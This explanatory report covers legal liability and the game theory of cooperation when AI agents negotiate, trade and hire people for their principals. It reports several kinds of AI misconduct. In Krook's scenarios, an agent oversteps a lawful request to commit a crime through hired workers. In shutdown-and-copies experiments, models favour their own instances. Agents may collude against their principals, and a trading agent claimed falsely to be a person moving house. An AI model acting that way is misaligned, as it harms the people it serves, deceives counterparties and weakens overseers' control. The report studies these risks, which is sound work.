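Under the directive, the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court can presume the defect or the causal link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. Manufacturers cannot use contract terms to avoid this liability.

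But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help Tomas recover his 2,000 euros. If the subagent had told him that a faulty gas heater was safe and the fumes had injured him, he might have a claim under the directive. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Whether people can recover losses like Tomas's therefore still depends mostly on national law.

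### Contract terms that move the loss

A contract can move a loss from one party to another. Gabison and Xian apply the economist Ronald Coase's argument that parties can bargain over who bears a risk once the law has made clear who would otherwise bear it. Providers have a strong reason to bargain, because they cannot predict how customers will use their agents.

Frankfurt Kurnit points out that an agreement between a provider and a business customer does not bind consumers or regulators. Tomas never accepted the terms of Mara's provider, so those terms cannot take away any claim he has. But they can prevent Mara from recovering what she pays him. If she pays the provider 20 euros a month and it capped its liability at three months' fees, she would get back 60 of the 2,000 euros. EU consumer law may invalidate a cap that is unfair to her. Some contracts do not address the matter. When Vogel's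 organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis at an invented company, the executives taking part found that the company's vendor contracts did not settle who is responsible for an agent's errors.

### What banks now make their customers accept

Some American banks have written much more explicit terms. In November 2026, Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using third-party AI agents. If a customer lets an agent into an account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. If the login then leaks to somebody else, Citi will treat that person's actions as authorised too. The customer is also responsible when an agent exceeds its authority, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". These terms don't apply to AI tools Citi provides.

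Other banks' terms are milder. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) lets the bank treat requests made through a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* lets the bank treat an agent's instructions as authorised, subject to applicable law, until the customer changes the login or tells the bank that the agent's permission has ended.

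These terms cannot override the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its rules, Regulation E. The Act and Regulation E limit what consumers lose through unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen card or login within two business days. The limit does not protect a consumer who gave another person access, even if that person took more than the consumer allowed. The consumer remains liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. Truist's terms are similar.

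An AI agent is not legally a person, so how this exception applies is unclear. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, thinks the limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026) warns that agents could instead dramatically increase what banks owe under the same rules. When an agent simply overspends, the association's view seems more likely to prevail, because if the agent counts as someone with access, the exception applies, and if it counts as a tool, the customer made the transfer.

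A leaked login is different because the customer never gave the thief access. The Act does not let consumers sign away its protection, so Citi's clause on leaked logins probably goes further than the Act allows for ordinary consumers. The clause may still discourage customers from asking for their money back. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (December 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents were unfair.

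Several banks also try to keep agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi does not allow third-party agents to log in to accounts. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Liability may not be the banks' only concern, since they have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

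A court decision has strengthened the position of companies that block agents. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts. Customers had asked the agent to log in, but Amazon had not authorised it. By June the case was before an appeals court.

### Chains of subagents from several providers

Suppose three companies are involved instead of one. Mara's agent comes from the first company and engages the second company's subagent to answer questions, and the subagent runs on the third company's model. Gabison and Xian think Mara's choice of the first agent could count as negligent selection, while the agent's later choice of a subagent is more likely to raise a question of negligent supervision. Mara would find it hard to meet that standard if she did not know the second company existed.

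She also has a contract only with the first company. If the subagent made up the answer, she would have to claim against the first company, which would then have to claim against the second. A liability cap in either contract could leave her or the first company bearing part of the loss. The EU's directive avoids this for injuries and property damage, because the injured person can claim the whole amount from any liable company and let the companies divide it among themselves.

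Courts could also treat a provider as a legal agent of its customer. PYMNTS describes a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that the screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be liable. The ruling did not establish that Workday discriminated. Under this approach, Tomas would still have to find the company whose subagent wrote the sentence. Frankfurt Kurnit expects cases about chains of agents from different vendors, but they had barely begun to reach the courts by mid-2026.

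### Agents that hire people

An agent can also hire people to act for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise jobs for humans. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user, David, outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. The same arrangement could be used for a crime if an agent divided the work so that each person it hired saw only a harmless errand.

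Under English law, a person who plots a crime and gets someone unwitting to carry it out is guilty as if they had done it themselves. But an AI agent cannot be guilty, because the law does not treat it as having a mind. In one of Krook's scenarios, the user asks only for something lawful and the agent goes further, so neither the user nor the hired worker has criminal intent. In the other scenarios, the user is anonymous, or deliberately sends a team of agents to commit a crime through hired workers. A deliberate user is much easier to blame, if investigators can find them.

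The law treats encouragement from a chatbot differently from the same words from a person. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A chatbot had told him his plan was wise, and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook argues that a person who said the same things would probably have been guilty of helping to bring about the crime.

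Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and offences based on intent for people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm. The proposal gives users a good reason not to give an agent a credit card and an open-ended goal. It seems harsh on the workers, who may have less information than anyone else involved. A courier with one sealed parcel cannot know the agent's plan, and the threat of prosecution would mainly lead couriers to refuse work from agents.

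Civil law can already hold such workers liable for innocent mistakes. Suppose Mara's agent pays a man to clear her storage room, and he takes a neighbour's bicycle to the dump. In England and the United States, he may have to compensate the neighbour even though he honestly believed the bicycle was Mara's. He might have a claim against Mara for sending him, but he would need to find her to pursue it.

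### Who bears Tomas's 2,000 euros

Tomas has one more option that does not depend on the agent's state of mind. If permission to keep pets was part of the deal, Mara has broken her contract, and in many legal systems she owes compensation whether or not she was at fault. This is often his best claim. The likely results, before any insurance, are as follows:

| Route | What Tomas must show | Who probably bears the 2,000 euros |
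|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Permission for pets was part of the deal | Mara |
| Vicarious liability | A human agent would have committed a wrong by saying the same thing | Mara |
| Negligence by Mara | She chose or supervised the agent carelessly | Mara if she was careless, otherwise Tomas |
| Negligence by the provider | It was careless and owed him a duty to prevent financial loss | Usually Tomas |
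| The EU's product liability rules | A defect caused a kind of damage that the directive covers | Tomas |

If Mara pays, her contract with the provider determines how much she can recover. With the 60-euro cap, she would bear the remaining 1,940 euros herself.

The choice of route also affects who has a reason to prevent the next false statement. Suppose one letting in 1,000 ends in a loss like Tomas's, so the average loss is 2 euros per letting. For 50 cents per letting, the provider could check every statement against the owner's notes, which would prevent nine out of ten such losses. The check is worthwhile because it costs 50 cents and saves an average of 1.80 euros.

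If Tomas bears the loss, the provider saves 50 cents by leaving out the check. If Mara bears it, she would pay 50 cents more for a safer agent, but she cannot tell which agents are safer. Reading all the messages herself would take far more than 2 euros' worth of her time. Coase's bargain fails here because Mara lacks the information she needs to make it.

If the provider is liable for negligence, it has a reason to install the check, since a court would probably find it careless not to. Mara or Tomas would still bear the remaining average loss of 20 cents. Under strict liability the provider would pay that too, so it would also gain from improving the check. It would probably pass the cost on to customers through a price that reflected the risk.

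If strict liability made the provider pay even when the mistake was in Mara's own notes, she would have less reason to get them right. Gabison and Xian refer to the principle that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. On that principle, Mara should pay if she wrote that pets were allowed, and the provider should pay if the model made it up. Present law usually lets Tomas collect from Mara in both cases, but gives her no reliable way to recover the cost of an invented answer from the provider.

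## How delegation changes the conditions for cooperation

Suing over 2,000 euros takes time, and most people who deal with strangers never expect to go to court. They rely more on cheats losing future business. In game theory, this threat is enough to keep people honest only under certain conditions, and delegating to AI agents changes several of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Mara's agent can describe the flat accurately or mislead Tomas about it. His agent can do the same with his income and references. Suppose the results are worth these points to their principals, with Mara's points first:

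| | Tomas's agent is honest | Tomas's agent misleads |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara's agent is honest** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Mara's agent misleads** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Tomas's agent is honest, Mara gets 5 points by misleading him and 3 by being honest. If his agent misleads her, she gets 1 by misleading him too and 0 by being honest. Misleading him is better for her either way, and the same is true for Tomas. They therefore end up with 1 point each, when they would have had 3 each if both had been honest.

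This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its four payoffs are the temptation to cheat (T = 5), the reward when both cooperate (R = 3), the punishment when both cheat (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure.

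Cooperation becomes possible if the same two sides keep meeting. Suppose each side values a point in the next round at δ of a point in this one. A δ of 0.9 could mean, for example, that there is a 90% chance of another round. Each side cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Honesty is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

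δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, honesty is worth 30 points and cheating is worth 14. *CoopEval* (2026) points out that the threat of punishment works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, neither has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so the threat also fails in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if one side always cheats, the other's best response is to cheat too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled laboratory data on 2,415 people. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% would raise experienced players' first-round cooperation from 20% to 81%.

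With AI agents, cooperation also depends on whose δ applies. Mara may let her flat only once in five years, so she has little future business to protect, but her agent's provider arranges lettings every day. Delegation can therefore support cooperation if the provider would lose customers over a bad reputation, but it can undermine cooperation if the reputation belongs only to an agent that somebody can discard.

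### Cheats who return under a new name

The threat of punishment works only if others recognise the cheat, and an agent can change its name cheaply. Let ρ be the probability that others recognise a cheat. A recognised cheat gets P in every later round, while an unrecognised one returns as a newcomer whom everyone trusts and gets R. Cheating once is then worth

T + δ[ρP + (1 − ρ)R]/(1 − δ).

Honesty is still worth R/(1 − δ), so it is at least as good when

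δρ(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

With the payoffs above, R − P and T − R are both 2, so ρ must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. Others must recognise 11% of cheats at δ = 0.9, 67% at δ = 0.6, and all of them at δ = 0.5. If nobody recognises cheats, cheating gives the higher payoff however much the players value the future.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation depends on more than names. They list eight conditions it requires, including that past behaviour predicts future behaviour and that a bad reputation hurts whoever has it. A developer can change the model or prompt behind an agent's name, so the agent's record may describe what was in effect a different agent. Hu and colleagues trace all eight conditions to having a body that lasts and can suffer. They conclude that reputation cannot govern AI agents and propose constraining in advance what agents can do.

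This argument goes too far, because companies also lack bodies and still protect their brands. The condition on ρ requires only that whoever controls the agent loses something when others recognise it as a cheat. The argument is strong against ratings that attach only to agents, but much weaker against ratings that attach to Mara or her provider.

A good reputation can also make cheating more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model a service that attracts more business as its reputation improves. It then has more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal. For example, a letting agent with a perfect record might hold deposits for 100 flats instead of two.

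One remedy they study is a stake, money that the agent's operator puts up beforehand and forfeits if the agent cheats. In the example above, losing more than 2 points would cancel the gain from cheating, even if the agent returned under a new name the next day. But the stake only works if someone establishes that the agent cheated before the operator gets the money back. Gatta and colleagues also note that tying up money makes honest business more expensive, which may reduce the effort put into good service.

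*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a system that lets anyone register an agent and collect ratings for it on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent. People were also using fake identities to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains in the study, so a good rating in such a system is weak evidence that an agent is honest.

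### Making newcomers earn trust

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem long before AI agents. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Anybody can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, players could punish only those who had cheated and trust everyone else. If players can change names freely, that rule fails because cheaters can return as newcomers. Everyone could threaten to stop cooperating for good if anyone cheated even once, but then one player's mistake would end all cooperation.

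The rule that works requires newcomers to cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Friedman and Resnick mention people who traded cards for the game Magic online, where the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

In the example above, suppose a newcomer gets 0 in the first round and 3 in every later one. At δ = 0.9, starting again is worth 27 points instead of 30. A cheat gets 5 now plus 0.9 × 27 = 24.3 from starting again, a total of 29.3, so honesty is slightly better even if nobody ever recognises a cheat. At δ = 0.6, one round at 0 isn't quite enough to deter cheating, which is worth 7.7 compared with 7.5 for honesty.

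Honest newcomers face the dues too. Friedman and Resnick calculate that the dues reduce the average payoff by a share of α/(2 − α), which is about 5% if players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1) and 11% if they stay for five. They also prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. AI agents could increase this loss. If providers gave their agents a new name for every task, almost every agent would be a newcomer and none would have time to earn trust.

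An entry fee for each name would also discourage cheats, but a fee high enough to deter the rich would exclude the poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. The issuer checks who is asking, but cryptography keeps it from learning which pseudonym they receive. In their model, this would restore full cooperation without revealing anyone's real name. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to Mara rather than to her agent, since she could otherwise get a new one by starting another agent.

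Punishments should also allow for mistakes. An agent that makes one false statement in every 100 deals, without anyone intending it, has an even chance of making one within 69 deals. Permanent punishment would then exclude many honest principals. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) therefore looks for the least severe punishment that still deters cheating when players can leave and start again with someone else.

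### Delegation as commitment

Even if both sides are honest, they have to divide the gain. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can benefit by giving up the freedom to make concessions. One way is to send an agent with instructions it cannot change.

Between Mara's minimum of 1,500 euros and Tomas's maximum of 1,700, there are 200 euros a month to share. Suppose that two flexible agents would settle at 1,600. If Mara's agent visibly cannot go below 1,650, Tomas's agent does best to accept 1,650, because that still leaves Tomas 50 euros better off than his limit and refusing leaves him with nothing. But Tomas can use the same tactic by sending an agent that cannot go above 1,550. The monthly gains are as follows, with Mara's first:

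| | Tomas's agent is flexible | Tomas's agent cannot exceed 1,550 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara's agent is flexible** | 100, 100 | 50, 150 |
| **Mara's agent cannot go below 1,650** | 150, 50 | 0, 0 |

If both commit, no rent satisfies both agents and the 200 euros are lost. Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each side wants to commit if the other stays flexible. If each commits half the time without knowing what the other will do, neither can gain by changing how often it commits. A quarter of the deals then fail, and each side's average gain falls from 100 euros to 75.

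A commitment helps only if the other side can observe it in time. If Tomas's agent doesn't know about Mara's 1,650 minimum, it may hold out for 1,600, and Mara loses a tenant and gains nothing from the commitment. Announcing the minimum isn't enough, because an agent that could accept 1,500 could say the same.

The commitment must also be hard to undo. If Mara can change the minimum from her phone, Tomas's agent can wait for her to lower it. She could also start a second agent with a lower minimum, which is much easier than hiring a second broker. To be believable, the commitment would therefore have to apply to the flat rather than to one agent. For example, a letting platform could publish her minimum and refuse lower offers from any of her agents until a fixed date.

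Delegation can commit people to cooperation as well as to hard bargaining. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which groups were more likely to reach a shared goal when agents acted for their members. It suggests that choosing an agent's behaviour in advance keeps people from reacting emotionally to what others do along the way.

### Programs that read each other

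Software allows a kind of commitment that people find very hard to make. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose Mara and Tomas play the prisoner's dilemma this way, and each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects (cheats). Both programs cooperate, and Mara and Tomas get 3 points each. If Tomas submits any other program, Mara's program defects and he gets at most 1 point.

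Neither player can gain by switching to a different program, even though they play only once and have no reputations. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The idea is older, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it to papers from 1984 and 1988.

This equilibrium is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the first program does. Mara's and Tomas's agents run on the same model, but they would fail the test because their prompts differ.

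*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a more robust program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true", then it can prove the claim itself.

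If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement proved would be true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate, and they do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the full derivation. The two programs need not be identical, and neither will cooperate with a program that defects.

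Nobody can yet prove such things about a language model. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) is about programs that simulate each other and copy what the other would do. This can work even when the programs are hard to interpret. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program cooperates without simulating in a small share of cases. If that share is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average.

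In bargaining, however, a simulation can reveal secrets. If Tomas's agent could run a copy of Mara's, it could offer the copy one rent after another until it found her 1,500-euro minimum. A platform could prevent this by running both agents privately and reporting only the result, but it would then have access to both sides' limits, which would create a conflict of interest.

### Safe Pareto improvements

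A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Mara and Tomas would both gain from avoiding the case where both agents commit and no deal happens, but they may not agree on what should replace it. If each expects the other side to give way, Mara expects a rent of 1,650 and Tomas expects 1,550, so both see agreeing on 1,600 as a loss. Each also has a reason to exaggerate what they expect.

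They could agree to use 1,600 only when both agents commit. But committing would then carry no risk, so both would always do it and the rent would always be 1,600. If Mara would otherwise have got 1,650, she would be worse off.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 to get round this problem. The players change the game in advance so that each does at least as well as in the original game, however they would have played it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that renegotiate when their first choices would lead to a wasteful result.

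Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for changes that improve the outcomes but keep the players' incentives the same. In one of their methods, the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on how the game turns out. For the flat, it could work like this:

1. An investor pays Mara and Tomas 20 euros a month each, whatever happens.
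2. Their agents bargain as before.
3. If both agents commit, Mara and Tomas sign at 1,600 anyway, but give the investor their whole gain of 200 euros a month.

Every figure in the table of gains rises by 20, so Mara's 150 becomes 170 and the 0 that each side got from a failed deal becomes 20. Committing is therefore exactly as attractive as before, and the two sides don't have to agree on who would have given way. If both agents commit a quarter of the time, the investor receives an average of 50 euros a month from deals that would otherwise have failed, and pays 40.

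The method assumes the agents will play the new game the same way as the old one. That is reasonable for players who respond only to payoffs, but people and language models also respond to wording. *Social physics* cites an experiment in which people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". Similarly, an agent might bargain differently if its prompt mentions an investor.

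The improvement is also safe only for the players. Mara and Tomas could secretly tell their agents never to commit at the same time, and the investor would then pay 40 euros a month for nothing.

### Do copies have reason to expect the same choice?

Mara's and Tomas's agents might cooperate for a simpler reason: they run on the same model. Two exact copies that get the same prompt and run without randomness will make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will then get either 3 points each for cooperating or 1 point each for defecting, which seems to favour cooperation.

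The opposing argument is that one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) notes that this situation closely resembles Newcomb's problem, a long-standing puzzle about whether to act on what a choice causes or on what it is evidence for.

For someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the other agent's, the answer depends on how alike the agents are. Let r be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3r on average, and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better if r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two instances with identical prompts might exceed that threshold. Mara's and Tomas's agents have different prompts and opposite goals, so a shared model alone gives them much less reason to expect the same choice.

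Similarity between the agents can even do harm. If the model they share tends to commit to a position early in a negotiation, both agents will do so and the deal over the flat will fail.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested how three models treat copies of themselves. They told each model that it was an instance that had to earn credits to keep running, and let it choose how to divide credits and tasks with another instance. In one setting, they told the model that its score would be averaged over many simulated runs. A model that expected its copies to choose as it did could then gain by cooperating with them.

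Only Claude Fable 5.1 favoured its copies in that setting, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more selfish. In the basic setting, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted being shut down so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for its "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. Perrault and Wilder warn that models may behave differently elsewhere. Still, because this preference depended on one word, it is a poor basis for predicting whether two agents will cooperate.

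### When cooperation becomes collusion

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the agreement. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects do best together by staying silent, which weakens the prosecutor's case. Now suppose Mara's neighbour has a similar flat to let, and both landlords' agents keep asking for a high rent instead of undercutting each other. With the same payoffs as before, they can sustain this when δ is at least one half, and tenants like Tomas pay higher rent as a result. Better recognition of cheats would help the landlords too, because they could more easily punish whoever undercut the other.

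The two agents may not need to agree. If they run on the same model and get similar prompts, they could separately arrive at the same high rent. The tenants would lose as much as they would from a deliberate agreement, but it would be harder to show that anyone did wrong.

Agents can also collude against the people they act for. Mara's and Tomas's agents could add an unnecessary 30-euro service fee that goes to their provider, which would harm both Mara and Tomas. If Mara's agent gave up 50 euros only because Tomas's agent was a copy of it, that would harm only Mara. A reasonable test for collusion is whether each principal would accept the arrangement if they understood it, and whether it harms anyone else.

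The reason two copies cooperate affects how dangerous this is. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent that cooperates because its copy shares its goals can be expected to stop when their goals conflict, as Mara's and Tomas's do over the rent. An agent that values its copy's success as an end in itself can be expected to continue. They cite incidents in which instances of OpenAI models cooperated during training, often in ways that reduced an individual instance's chance of completing its task. It is unclear from the public evidence which motive those instances had.

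*The Artificial Self* argues that AI systems may be unusually good at coordinating across instances. A reader replied that this mainly applies to groups that developers design to work together, such as teams of coding agents. Mara's and Tomas's agents are not such a group, but they could become one if their provider trained them to close deals together. A letting platform could make favouritism between copies less likely by hiding each agent's model from the other, but they could still make the same choices independently.

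## What happens when agents bargain and cooperate for people

Game theory predicts how agents will behave if each consistently pursues its principal's payoff. When researchers let agents trade people's belongings, share costs and work in large teams, the agents often departed from those predictions.

### A week of trading by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents did all the buying and selling. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's prompt. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

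The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants did not know which until they completed a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and their owners met to hand over the goods.

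One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had predicted his taste correctly but had no information about the snowboard he owned. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into the role of a person chatting online.

A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how much an agent learns from a short interview. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for another book. They also ranked ten books, and the agents put pairs of these books in the same order as their owners 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but reported that the market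 fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners.

### Who loses when agents differ in quality

In the two mixed markets of Project Deal, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. By comparing sales of the same item across the four markets, the researchers estimated that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. On these estimates, an item would cost $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. Some differences were much larger. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer.

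The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities. The raw averages are even less reliable. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of a given item, and much of it probably arose because the two groups bought different things.

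People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people had seen the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary customer would see only one, and would have even less reason to suspect that a better agent could have paid less.

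Agency law offers such a customer little help, because even a human agent who merely bargained less well than another would usually not breach the duty of loyalty or the duty of care.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the instruction made no significant difference, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. In the follow-up study, the researchers re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

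Asking prices may matter more than tone when language models bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models accurately worked out what the other side valued but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. The sale of a lab-grown ruby in Project Deal fits this pattern. Opus asked for $60 and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked for $40 and got $35. If rents work the same way, Mara may gain more by raising her asking rent than by telling her agent to be tough.

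Project Deal took place in an unusually friendly setting. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered to trade with colleagues using the company's models. Anthropic also did not try to make the market especially competitive. Among strangers, people might try to trick an agent into revealing its limit. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model can get better prices, but it cannot show how large the advantage would be in an ordinary market.

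### Sharing a cost through simple programs

Agents may also have to decide how much to give up for the group, for example when each household in a building has an agent that decides how much to draw from a common battery. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of problem in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, before language models could act as agents. Six players started with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, they all kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose everything.

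If every player pays 2 units in every round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20. But a player who pays less keeps more, as long as the others make up the difference.

In some groups, people made their own choices. In others, each person chose one of five simple programs, which then played all ten rounds. Three of the programs each paid a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4). The other two responded to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round. One stopped paying if the rest had paid more than their share, and the other stopped if they had paid less.

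Eight of the 12 human groups (67%) reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups that used programs (87%). Payoffs were more unequal in the groups that used programs. The researchers suggest that choosing a program in advance works as a commitment device.

These numbers are weak evidence that delegating has an effect. If two more human groups had succeeded, the rates would have been 83% and 87%. If delegating had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time.

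A larger experiment by several of the same researchers had a different result. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested 115 groups of four, some of which programmed their own agents. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, but only 42 of the 71 groups with agents did. The gap came mainly from games in which players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, where 91% of the groups without agents succeeded, compared with about half of those with agents.

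The groups with agents paid in at least as much on average, but their totals varied more, so more of them missed the target. People playing for themselves could add money near the end if their group was short, while people with agents could not. Commitment therefore keeps people from abandoning a plan, but it also keeps them from correcting it.

The two experiments also had different stakes. In the later one, the chance of losing everything was 50%, so members of a group that contributed nothing would keep 20 units each on average, the same as in a group that met the target exactly. Missing the target was much worse in the earlier game, from 2022.

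### Language models in the same game

Someone who chooses a program that always pays 2 units knows exactly what it will do, but a language model has no such rule, and its behaviour depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play the six-player game and varied the chance of losing everything from 0 to 100%.

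Four of the five paid about 20 units whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, although this cost them money and helped nobody. People respond much more to the size of the risk. In the original experiment with these rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy earned more on average, but they went on paying the same amounts. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own payoff mattered had a larger effect. Two models that had been paying about 20 units at zero risk then paid almost nothing. A principal may therefore be able to change a model's behaviour by stating something that seems obvious.

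Mixed groups did badly if one agent contributed too little. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly its share and never missed the target when playing with copies of itself. But groups of one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Grok 4.20 had the opposite fault and usually paid far more than its share, so groups that included it tended to succeed while its partners kept more of their money. In this game the owner of the most generous agent would lose out, rather than the owner of the less capable one, as in Project Deal. Anyone who compared earnings within a single group would conclude that Qwen was the best agent to have. When Huynh and colleagues simulated six players who copied whichever model earned more, the groups reached the target 47%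 of the time at 90% risk, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In larger populations, imitation favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk.

The study used ten games per condition and mostly fast, cheap models, so its rankings may not last. It still gives a strong reason not to apply the 2022 result to today's agents. The people in that experiment chose a fixed rule, and any benefit may have come from the choice being fixed. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists how simple delegates compare with those based on language models as a question for future research.

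### Advisers, coaches and delegates

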